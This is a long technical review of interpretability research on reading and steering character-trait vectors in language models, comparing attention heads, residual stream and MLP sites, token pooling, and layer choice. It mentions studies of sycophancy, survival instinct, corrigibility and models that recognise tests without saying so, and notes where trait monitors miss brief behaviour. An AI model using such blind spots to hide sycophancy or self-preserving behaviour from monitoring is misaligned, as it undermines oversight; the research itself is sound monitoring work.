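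Izawa and colleagues compared five sites by trying a range of strengths at each. They found the best trait score available at each level of coherence from 80 upwards, and averaged over those levels. These are three of their results for making a model show a trait:

| Where they added the vector | Humour, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
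| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the attention block | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| The three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| The three heads plus heads that oppose them | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Each model had 12 comparisons, six for raising traits and six for suppressing them. The three heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The stream after attention did best in Llama's other three, which were raising evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The stream after the MLP, the usual site for trait vectors, generally did worst.

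The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the stream, because the researchers chose the layer by steering the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs, and they seem to have used that layer for all five sites. In Llama this was layer 14, but their earlier experiments on the stream used layer 16, which previous work had recommended.

More importantly, steering a head is a way of steering the stream. The researchers add a fixed vector to the head's output, which a matrix then maps into the stream. The matrix is linear, so the effect is identical to adding a different fixed vector to the stream just after attention. The same is true of steering the whole attention block. The last four rows of the table therefore describe changes to the stream at the same point and differ only in which vector the researchers added.

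These results suggest that a trait vector from the stream contains a lot besides the trait, and that keeping only what three heads wrote removes much of it. They don't show that the stream is the wrong place to intervene. The unrelated material also affects reading, because a projection onto the stream's trait vector will pick it up. But other components probably carry part of the hallucination trait in Llama, since the vector from three heads scored only 38.5 there, compared with 56.3 for the full stream vector.

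### The best place to change a trait may not be the best place to read it

The choice of site matters for reading even when the same direction is used at each site. If a researcher took the cleaner direction from the three heads and projected the stream onto it, the result would still include anything that other components had written along that direction. Reading the heads' own outputs would leave this out. Izawa and colleagues tested how well interventions at each site change behaviour, but did not test how well a trait can be detected there.

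Genadi and colleagues tested probes on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention heads of Gemma-3-4B to see how well each distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples. The best probe on the stream reached 99.6% accuracy and the best on MLP outputs reached 97.3%, while only a small subset of heads gave high accuracy. The task may have been easy, because in the paper's example the sycophantic reply begins by telling the user that they are "absolutely correct". Still, no other site could do much better than 99.6%.

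The researchers then steered each site along the directions that the probes had learned, and measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer:

| Site of steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the stream didn't help Gemma. It appeared to help Llama, but adding a random vector to the attention heads helped slightly more, bringing the rate down to 42.7%. The stream was therefore excellent for detecting this behaviour but poor for changing it, at least with these directions.

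The stream isn't always the best place to read from. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect conversations in which a user seeks dangerous help with biology or chemistry. They compared the stream with attention and MLP outputs in three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, using a measure of detection that emphasises low false-alarm rates. The best alternative outperformed the stream by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points in biology, and MLP outputs outperformed it by 6.6 to 12 points in chemistry.

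The result is a little surprising because the stream probes read all layers at once. Subtracting the stream at one layer from the stream at the next gives exactly what the later layer wrote, and a linear probe can learn to do this subtraction. So the stream probes had access to each layer's total contribution, although they couldn't separate its attention output from its MLP output. They may have done worse partly because training didn't find the useful combination of layers.

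He and colleagues also probed for harmful requests, which may depend more on subject matter than a trait does. Both they and Genadi and colleagues trained probes to learn a direction from labelled examples, whereas traits are usually read by projecting onto a mean difference. The evidence makes the stream a questionable default for reading traits, but it doesn't establish a better one.

Researchers also disagree about the best place to make changes. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small modules that adjust the stream at the end of every layer. These modules had 0.04% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of its average accuracy on reasoning tasks. They argue that intervening on an MLP's output misses what attention and the earlier stream contribute. In a Llama model, the MLP's output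 was 40% to 70% as large as the stream at the end of the layer.

By contrast, *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) found that attention tolerated stronger steering than MLP outputs did in a software test generation task. The best site depends on the method, which isn't surprising, since a trained module can learn to avoid harmful side effects while a mean difference is fixed in advance.

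Comparing sites can help show where a property arises, as well as which site is best to read. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how a model weighs pain and pleasure in its choices, recorded the stream before and after each layer, along with the attention and MLP outputs. If a property is easy to detect after a layer but not before it, that layer probably introduced it or changed how the model represents it. Comparing the attention and MLP outputs then helps show whether attention brought the information in from other tokens or the MLP computed it from what was already there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this approach "localization by comparison".

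### Neurons and circuits

Researchers can also look for a trait in individual MLP neurons, each of which computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a high value is hard to interpret. A trait that involves thousands of neurons would also be hard to find by examining them one at a time.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how a model reaches a particular output. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), they used it to study how a persona changes an answer. They told Claude Haiku 3.5 it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when it was given no persona or told it was a graduate student.

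The researchers built an attribution graph, which traces how the model's features contribute to an output. A feature is a pattern of activation that a separately trained network picks out, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it. In this graph, "preschool student" activated a feature for preschool-age children, which led to features for role-playing as a child. These strengthened a feature for not knowing the answer.

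A second influence was a feature for problems that are hard to solve. It was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the preschooler persona did answer. It was also active under the graduate-student prompt, so it wasn't enough by itself to prevent an answer. Strengthening it on the easier question made the preschooler persona more likely to decline. The researchers also tested the first preschool feature without a system prompt. When they strengthened it threefold and asked the model its age, the output was "I'm 5 years old!"

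A trait vector for childishness would probably give a high reading on the original reply, but it wouldn't show that the persona had suppressed an answer the model had learned, or that the question's difficulty mattered. But the graph covers a single prompt, and Anthropic presents it as a preliminary result. Unlike a projection, it also doesn't give a score for comparing thousands of responses.

Researchers can start with the stream and work back to the components. Because the stream is a sum, its projection onto a trait vector splits exactly into contributions from the embedding and from each head and neuron. A researcher who sees an unusually high sycophancy reading can list the heads that contributed most to it. This list covers only direct contributions, so finding the earlier components that influenced those heads requires interventions or a circuit analysis.

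## What averaging over tokens keeps and loses

The usual procedure averages a response's activations at a layer across its tokens. This makes sense if a trait is present through most of the response, because averaging preserves what the tokens share and shrinks what varies between them. Averaging can hide a trait that shows only briefly.

Projection is linear, so projecting the average activation gives the same number as projecting every token's activation and averaging the results. So you can work out the effect of averaging from one number per token instead of 3,584.

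### The shared part and the token-specific part

Let pₜ be the projection at token t. Split it into a part c that every token in the response shares and a part eₜ that belongs to that token alone:

pₜ = c + eₜ

The average over n tokens is then

p̄ = c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

The shared part comes through at full strength. The token-specific parts partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on their correlation. Suppose each has an average of zero and a variance of s², and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average around c:

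variance of p̄ = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The square root of this is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and c. For s = 1 it comes to:

| Tokens in the response | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.05 between any two tokens would be hard to notice, but it makes 100 tokens only as informative as 17 independent ones. It also keeps the standard deviation of the average above about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05) times that of a single token, so averaging over a response ten times as long is hardly more precise.

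In a real response, nearby tokens probably resemble each other more than distant ones do. If the correlation fades with distance, the error keeps falling as the response gets longer, though more slowly than in the r = 0 column. A correlation that never fades comes from something that lasts for the whole response, such as its topic or language. Averaging over tokens can't separate such a feature from a trait, because both are present throughout the response. That is one reason the procedure also averages over many questions and subtracts a control.

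Suppose a model answers a technical question normally but flatters the user in one clause. If the clause raises the projection by 2 on 5 of 100 tokens, the average rises by only 5 × 2/100 = 0.1. This is one standard error if r = 0 and less than half of one if r = 0.05, so the flattery would usually go unnoticed. A much weaker trait that raises the projection by 0.3 on every token would raise the average by 0.3.

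Taking the maximum over tokens has the opposite strengths. If the token-specific parts are independent and normally distributed, the largest among 100 tokens is typically about 2.5, and the flattering clause raises it to about 3.2. The weak trait raises it only to 2.8, which is hard to detect because the maximum varies by about 0.4 between responses. The maximum also grows with response length. In a 1,000-token response without flattery, it is typically 3.2, the same as in the 100-token response with the flattering clause.

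### Sparse autoencoders trained on averages

The calculation shows what averaging would do to a trait under simple assumptions. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out what the averages of real responses contain. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers normally train it on the activations of single tokens, and many of its features then respond to particular words or syntax.

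Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on averages instead of individual tokens. They ran conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real chats, through Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the residual stream at layer 19 of 28 over each response. This gave about 1.58 million averages, and they trained on each one three times. For comparison, they trained a second SAE on the 266 million individual tokens, about 168 per response. Both SAEs have 32,768 features and use about 128 of them at a time.

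They then measured how well each SAE reconstructed both kinds of activation. The error below is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions, divided by the squared length of the activations. An SAE that output only zeros would have an error of 1.

| | Error on averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| SAE trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |

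Each SAE did well on the kind of activation it was trained on and badly on the other kind. On single tokens, the SAE trained on averages did worse than outputting all zeros. An average activation is therefore unlike the activation at any one token, much as the average roll of a die, 3.5, is not a possible roll.

Projecting each token's activation onto a trait direction and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the activations first. The order does matter for cosine similarity. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the trait direction is (1, 0). Each token has a cosine of 0.32 with the trait direction, but their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1. So a cosine computed from a response's average activation can't be compared with one computed from a single token.

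In the project's best-known example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the response gives 95 instead of 88. The most active features in the SAE trained on single tokens concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while those in the SAE trained on averages included one that the researchers' labelling model had described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

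This example is limited evidence because the researchers chose it by hand, and the responses that activate the feature most are wrong answers to almost identical puzzles. The feature may respond to a kind of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong rather than to the error itself. Giving the model the same puzzle with the answer 88 would help distinguish these two explanations. Qwen also didn't write these responses, so even a true error feature might only reflect mistakes Qwen recognises in someone else's text.

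The researchers also ran two larger comparisons, each on 2,000 responses. In one, a judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read the descriptions of a response's active features and had to pick that response out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with features from averages and 95% of the time with features from single tokens, which were ranked by their highest activation anywhere in the response. Averaging had removed many of the specific words and details that make a response easy to identify.

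In the other comparison, the judge read a 24-field summary of the response, with fields such as topic, tone and certainty, and chose which of two feature lists covered the summary more completely. In a short account of the work published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the judge preferred the features from averages 77% of the time. The full paper gives 79.7% in its main results and 74.8% in an appendix.

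The judge's preference for the averages depended on how the researchers ran it. When they supplied the first few words of its answer, a common way to keep answers in a fixed format, it preferred the averages only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, preferred them 68% of the time without those words and 84% with them. A text-similarity measure that didn't use a judge also scored the averages higher, but only slightly (0.663 against 0.647 for the best alternative based only on single tokens). The averages probably give better coverage, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

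Der and colleagues also looked for features that were more active under trait prompts than under control prompts. For sycophancy, the top three features from averages were about friendly farewells, workplace praise and motivational messages, and a feature for compliments and flattery came sixth. For hallucination, the top feature was about declining to make predictions, which is nearly the opposite of the trait. An average evidently keeps a lot of the tone and genre that come with a trait. Training on averages is not the only way to get from tokens to a whole response. The researchers also found relevant features by adding up the activations of the SAE trained on single tokens over the response, such as one for encouraging phrases directed at users.

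### Mean, last token and maximum

Instead of averaging, researchers can take the activation at the last token of a text. Attention lets this activation draw on every earlier token, so it could contain a summary of the text. But the model also uses it to predict the next token, so much of it may encode information about what comes next.

Published comparisons of these pooling rules seem to conflict. Several favour the mean. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, built vectors for languages by subtracting the average activation on English examples from the average on the same examples in another language. They found that averaging over tokens worked consistently better than using the last token. The model of shared and token-specific parts predicts this, since nearly every word of a German text is some evidence that the text is German.

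In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) compared pooling rules for a persona that uses emoji. They recorded activations from prompts with and without an instruction to use emoji, each followed by a maths problem. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart, removed the direction it learned, and repeated this until a classifier could do no better than chance. Amplifying or suppressing the removed directions changed how many emoji the model used. The effect was strongest when they averaged activations over the whole prompt, and weaker when they used only the last token or only the instruction tokens.

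That result may partly reflect where the researchers intervened. They changed the activations at every token of the prompt, which favored directions estimated from every token over those estimated from one. The comparison also covers only one persona at one layer, and it uses prompt tokens, whereas trait vectors normally come from response tokens.

The mean also did better than the last token in a task far from personality. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which an AI agent's work first went wrong. They turned each step into one vector and scored it by how weakly it projected onto directions typical of steps in failed runs. Most of those steps are ordinary, so a weak projection marks a step as unusual. On one benchmark, using Qwen3.5-9B, they found the right step in 39% of cases with the mean and 29%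 with the last token. Across two models and four sets of tasks, the mean did better in seven comparisons and tied in one. They suggest that the last token mostly reflects what comes next. But they seem to have kept the layer and other settings chosen for the mean when they tested the last token, which would have put it at a disadvantage.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the last token to study truthfulness and sentiment. They gave three models questions with true or false answers, and positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The last token separated the labels better than the maximum over tokens did, for both properties and in all three models. This result doesn't show how the last token would have compared with the mean.

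It makes sense that the last token works on a true-or-false question, since a single word can make an answer false, and the words before it may be identical to those of a true answer. Only a token after that word can reflect the whole claim. An average over the answer would include many tokens from before the answer could be identified as true or false. A review's sentiment shows in more of its words, but a reader still can't judge the review as a whole until the end, since it can start with praise and finish with complaints.

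*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, by Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), suggests another way to reconcile the results. They trained probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Last-token pooling worked best for environmental sentences, and max pooling worked best for the other two. The prompts favored the last token because they included definitions of the topic and could end with a cue such as "Answer:". At that point the model is about to give a verdict, which isn't true at the end of an ordinary response.

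The researchers then built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many of the sentences were about the topic. This time the mean tracked that number best, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 depending on the model and topic. The pooling rule that had been most accurate at detecting the topic in single sentences had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.89.

A signal of 2 on a tenth of the tokens raises the mean by 0.2, and the same signal on half of the tokens raises it by 1. Because the mean rises with the share of tokens that carry the signal, it is good at measuring how much of a text contains the signal but weak at detecting a brief one.

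The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. They measured different properties, some of which may show at nearly every token and others in only a few words. Some studies compared the last token with the mean, while others compared it with the maximum. Some also judged a rule by how well it changed behaviour instead of how well it detected something. None compared all three rules on a trait like sycophancy in a model's own responses. The mean is a reasonable choice for a trait that shows throughout a response. It is riskier for hallucination, because the only sign may be a single invented date in an otherwise accurate answer.

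### Before and after the answer begins

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to pool. They can use the prompt, the last position before the answer, or the response itself, and each choice measures something somewhat different.

An average over the prompt tokens mostly reflects what the model has read, including its instructions and the user's message. It can help predict the response, but an instruction to be evil will show up in the average whether or not the model complies.

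The activation at the last position before the answer has already drawn on the whole prompt through attention, and the model uses it to choose the first token of its response. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, cite earlier research in which this activation predicted the emotion a model went on to express. They chose their token positions partly for this reason. They used SAE features from Gemma 3 4B to compare the model responding as the Assistant, playing a character such as an English teacher or a dog, and writing a story.

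Researchers read the residual stream at five tokens that mark the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that distinguished the settings being compared and had a consistent effect when used for steering. At the final boundary token, a newline, 18 features met both criteria at layer 9 of 34, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Information about how to respond seems to gather at this token around the middle of the network.

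Averaging reduces differences between activations that come from the tokens themselves. Reading a boundary token avoids those differences because the same five tokens separate the turns in every conversation. But the activations may still reflect the wording of the instructions. To reduce this risk, Danilov and colleagues rephrased prompts beginning "You are" as "You're" or "Respond as", and dropped boundary features that were no longer active in at least 40% of samples.

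Reading at this position also suits the definition of a trait as an average over all the responses a model might give. The activation there is the same whichever response the model samples, while an average over a response's tokens describes only that response. Sadeghi and Becker used this position for factual questions, training a probe on the last prompt token to predict whether at least one of six answers from the model would be correct.

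Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied the transition from prompt to answer in more detail, using prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". For each pair, he compared four prompts: a neutral one, one that changed only the persona, one that changed only the task, and one that changed both. If h₀ is the activation under the neutral prompt, Δ_persona the change from the persona alone and Δ_task the change from the task alone, then simple addition predicts that the activation with both is

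h₀ + Δ_persona + Δ_task

To test this, Xu replaced the real activation with the predicted one and measured how much the probabilities of the next ten tokens changed. He used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, and treated values below about 0.1 as a close match. Across 48 combinations of longer personas and tasks in Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence at layer 10 was 0.07 at the last prompt token and below 0.02 at the first two answer tokens. By layer 14 it had risen to 0.23 at the last prompt token and 0.06 at the answer tokens, and it kept rising in later layers.

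This gives some support to trait vectors. Subtracting control responses from trait responses works best if a persona adds roughly the same thing to the residual stream whatever the question. Here it nearly did, at least in the earlier layers and around the start of the answer.

Xu then tested whether the persona's contribution at the last prompt token caused the persona to appear in the response. He subtracted that contribution at layer 14 and let the model write 80 tokens. He counted a response as showing the persona if it contained any of a few characteristic words, such as "symptoms" for a doctor. The persona showed in 16 of 24 responses without the subtraction, in 15 with it, and in only one when the prompt didn't include the persona.

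The model could evidently still recover the persona, because later tokens can attend to the words in the prompt that describe it. The reverse experiment is consistent with this. Xu removed the persona from the prompt and inserted the activation that the full prompt produces at the last token. This reduced the median divergence from the full prompt's output only from 3.05 to 2.64. These tests used a small model, and the characteristic words are closer to subject matter than to character. Still, the results suggest that a reading just before the answer can be useful for predicting behaviour even though the activation there does little to cause it.

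Activations on response tokens give the most direct reading of what the model did, but they come too late to prevent it. They also reflect the text already written, so an activation in the middle of a flattering sentence may register that flattery, a plan to continue it, or both, and the average doesn't distinguish them. If the only aim is to find out whether the finished text is flattering, a judge model can read it directly.

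Researchers can still use a trait vector built from response averages to forecast a trait from a boundary token, but the cut-off used for response averages may not apply. A boundary token may have a higher or lower projection than a response average for reasons unrelated to the trait. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing boundary tokens only with each other.

### Response length

Giving every response equal weight ignores that short ones are noisier. If tokens were independent, the most precise estimate would weight a 100-token response ten times as heavily as a 10-token one. With a correlation of 0.05 between tokens, the ratio falls to about 2.4. Responses also differ in how much of the trait they show, which brings the best weights closer to equal. Equal weighting therefore probably loses little precision.

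A more serious problem arises when a trait appears mainly in one part of a response. Suppose a model opens every answer with ten flattering tokens that have a projection of 3, and every later token has a projection of 1. The average is 2 for a 20-token answer and 1.1 for a 200-token answer, although both flatter the user equally. If a researcher then asks the model for more detail, its sycophancy will seem to fall. Comparing responses of similar length would help, as would averaging over a fixed number of tokens from the start. (A short average is also more exposed to any single token with a very large activation.)

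Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested whether length explained their results. Always choosing the longest step found the error in only 8% to 20% of cases, and choosing the shortest did worse than chance. They also rescaled every step's vector to the same length, so that only its direction could matter. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons but stayed above chance. Text length therefore wasn't driving the scores, but vector length contributed to them. Similar checks would be easy to run for traits, starting with how well the number of tokens in a response predicts its trait reading.

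## Choosing a single layer

Recording the stream after each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers would give about 100,000 numbers per token. Researchers usually keep only the 3,584 numbers from one layer. They lose less information than the drop in size suggests, because the stream at any layer already includes what the earlier layers have added.

The choice of layer still matters, because each layer also changes the trait vector:

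v_next = v + (average written on trait responses) − (average written on control responses)

Suppose the trait vector is (3, 0). A layer that writes a difference of (0, 4) changes it to (3, 4), about 53 degrees from its original direction. If the layer writes a difference of (−2, 0) instead, it cancels two-thirds of the vector. A layer can also make a trait harder to read without changing the trait vector. Suppose the two averages stay 3 apart, but the standard deviation of individual responses around them rises from 1 to 6. The two sets then overlap so much that a reading of one response is nearly useless.

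The vector can change direction from one layer to the next, so researchers compute a separate one for each layer and normally compare an activation only with the vector from its own layer.

### The usual account of depth

Researchers often divide a language model's layers into three groups. Early layers process the input, middle layers hold abstract content, and the last layers prepare the next token. If this is right, the middle layers are the natural place to look for character traits.

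Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark proposed a more detailed version with four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in eight small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

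In the first of the four stages, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Consistent with this, attention in the early layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. In the second stage, the model builds more abstract features. In the third, which begins about halfway through the layers, it turns those features into predictions. In the fourth, at the very end, it removes features that it no longer needs and that would add noise to the prediction. Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

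A more recent study, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), supports the first stage. It used interventions to show that models assemble words mainly in their early layers, in every architecture tested. It also took a mean difference between words the model had assembled successfully and words it had not. Projecting the early-layer stream onto this direction separated the two groups, both for isolated words and for words in sentences. So an early layer can be a good place to read a property that early layers compute.

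Swapping two neighbouring middle layers has little effect on a model's output, so reading a trait one layer earlier or later in that range should usually make little difference.

### The Jacobian lens

Lad and colleagues based part of their account on the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. In the second stage, these predictions were still far from the model's final ones. But the logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, so it can miss content at an intermediate layer when later layers rotate the stream.

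Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the stream at one layer would change the final layer's stream, at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this relationship. They averaged the matrix over many token positions and 1,000 prompts:

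J = average of (change in the final stream) / (change in the stream at this layer)

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The output is a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that an activation like h tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity.

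For example, a middle layer might store "lemon" in the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, and later layers might copy it to the second coordinate, from which the unembedding matrix decodes it. If the middle-layer activation is (5, 0), the logit lens misses "lemon" because the second coordinate is still zero. Multiplying the activation by J first gives (0, 5), so "lemon" appears in the output.

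In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the "ook" in "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next token the model had to write.

Readings from many texts followed the same pattern. In roughly the first third of the model, they were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about 38% of the way through, they concentrated on a few words, and the top words often stayed the same from one token to the next. At about 92%, the lens became much better at predicting the next token, and its top words changed from token to token again. The paper calls the layers between these two points a workspace.

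This fits the three-part account well, but the researchers note that the noise in the early layers could mean either that those layers hold no such content or that the lens fails there. To test this without the lens, they replaced a country name in a sentence with a mixture of the embeddings of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country towards the other. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, so something does seem to change at that depth.

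The lens results don't establish whether the same change occurs for traits, because the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its components never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations. A flattering manner could show up in the remaining variance, including in layers where the lens gives only noise.

### Where the trait direction turns

Izawa and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between a trait's vectors at every pair of layers. A block of high values on the resulting map means that the trait's direction stays nearly the same across those layers.

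For all six traits in both main models, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one attention block, and then held steady through the last layer. The turn came in layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the same layers that contain the heads later used for steering.

The turn could have been a general change in how the models represent text. To check, the researchers averaged activations over responses to 1,000 ordinary questions and made the same kind of map. In Llama, these averages did not change sharply at the layers where the trait vectors did. In Qwen, the two maps looked somewhat alike, though the turn was much sharper for traits. The earlier finding that blocks in Qwen2.5-7B switch from mostly erasing to mostly strengthening between layers 17 and 20 also suggests a broader change around that depth. The evidence for a turn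 specific to traits is therefore stronger in Llama.

The turn comes at a relative depth of 71% in Qwen and 44% in Llama, so reading both models at the middle layer would mean reading Llama just after its turn and Qwen well before it. In a preliminary analysis of Gemma 3 12B, Izawa and colleagues found several turns rather than one.

The trait direction holds through the last layers, even though the Jacobian lens shows those layers switching to predicting the next token. Averaging over a response probably explains much of this, since it cancels most of what is specific to one token. This leaves a general preference for certain words, which would differ between a malicious response and a kind one.

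### Where personas differ most

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers where personas differ most. They used statements for 14 personas, including Big Five traits, ethical theories and political views. Each persona had one set of statements that matched it and another that did not. For example, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" matches extraversion. They ran the statements through three 32-layer models, kept the activation at the last token and reduced it to its principal components. The two sets differed greatly only in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer usually separated them best.

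The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure used. For agreeableness in Llama, the distance between the centres of the two sets grew almost 70-fold, from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31. But stream vectors also get longer with depth, which increases all distances. The silhouette score avoids this problem by comparing the distances within a set to the distances between sets. It rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, out of a maximum of 1. The score at layer 1 is already fairly high, perhaps because the two sets of statements differ in wording or punctuation.

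Cintas and colleagues and Izawa and colleagues can therefore both be right. In Llama, the trait direction could settle at layer 14 while the distance along it keeps growing until the last layer. The studies also measured different things. Cintas and colleagues had the models read short statements that someone else might have made, whereas trait vectors come from averages over a model's own responses. The maps from Izawa and colleagues are more relevant for choosing a layer at which to read those responses.

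### How researchers pick a layer

Fixing a relative depth in advance takes the least work. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer for most of their analyses, and Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model. One can also fix a band of layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of models that recognise a test without mentioning it, used the 38–92% workspace band from Anthropic's paper. It averaged its Jacobian lens scores over this band, which covered layers 24 to 58 in its model. A fixed depth can't be tuned to give a good result, but the turns in Qwen and Llama show how it could fall in a different part of the process in each model.

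A steering sweep takes more compute. Researchers add the trait vector at one layer at a time and keep the layer where it changes the responses most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this rule for persona vectors. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer, according to Izawa and colleagues, and chose layer 20 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 16 for every trait.

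*PERSONA* describes a sweep over layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Qwen2.5-7B, with a vector for each pole of the Big Five traits. Layer 20 gave the highest average trait score, 71 out of 100, and was best for eight of the ten vectors. This agrees with the location of the turn. But the sweep tested only every fifth layer, so a nearby layer may work better. The researchers also multiplied every vector by the same coefficient. Trait vectors can differ in length from layer to layer, so this may have steered the model more strongly at some layers than at others.

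For tasks with a one-token answer, there is an alternative that takes less compute. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens to measure how accessible an answer is at each layer, and predicted from this where steering would work. The method doesn't carry over easily to a trait like sycophancy, which has no single correct token.

### A separability index

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a method that does work for traits. At each layer, they projected the responses that they had used to build the vector back onto it. They then calculated how well the trait and control responses separate:

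d′ = |mean of trait projections − mean of control projections| / √(½ × (variance of trait projections + variance of control projections))

d′ is the gap between the two sets divided by the typical spread within them. In the earlier example, a gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives d′ = 3. If the standard deviation rises to 6, d′ falls to 0.5, so d′ shows when the spread obscures a trait, which the length of the trait vector does not. Multiplying every activation by 10 leaves d′ unchanged, so it can be compared across layers whose vectors have different lengths.

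Researchers already have these activations from building the vector, so calculating d′ takes almost no extra computation. Hundia and colleagues compared it with a full sweep in three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They studied five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and corrigibility, meaning acceptance of human correction. The full sweep covered 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and trying the top three layers took 15.

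The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut achieved:

| Activations used to build the vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| Mean over an open-ended response | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token before an open-ended response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of an open-ended response | 33% | 90% |

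The mean over a response, the usual choice for trait vectors, did best. Some failures don't show up in the medians. For survival instinct in Llama, steering at the best layer in the full sweep raised the score from 0.23 to 0.76, but the top three layers by d′ reached only 0.50.

A layer that separates two sets of responses may still misclassify individual ones. Hundia and colleagues checked whether a steered response fell on the trait side of the midpoint when it showed the behaviour. In multiple-choice questions, the response's side of the midpoint matched its behaviour almost perfectly for three behaviours, all with a d′ of about 5 or more. For sycophancy and survival instinct, where d′ was about 2, agreement was close to chance. In open-ended responses, agreement varied widely between models and behaviours, even though d′ still worked for choosing layers. Anyone who wants to monitor single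 responses therefore needs to test directly how well the layer classifies them.

### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Researchers use a steering sweep to find the layer where the vector changes behaviour most, and they often read traits at that layer too. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same depth is best for both reading and steering, measuring each at ten depths in their three models for truthfulness and sentiment. They measured reading with AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

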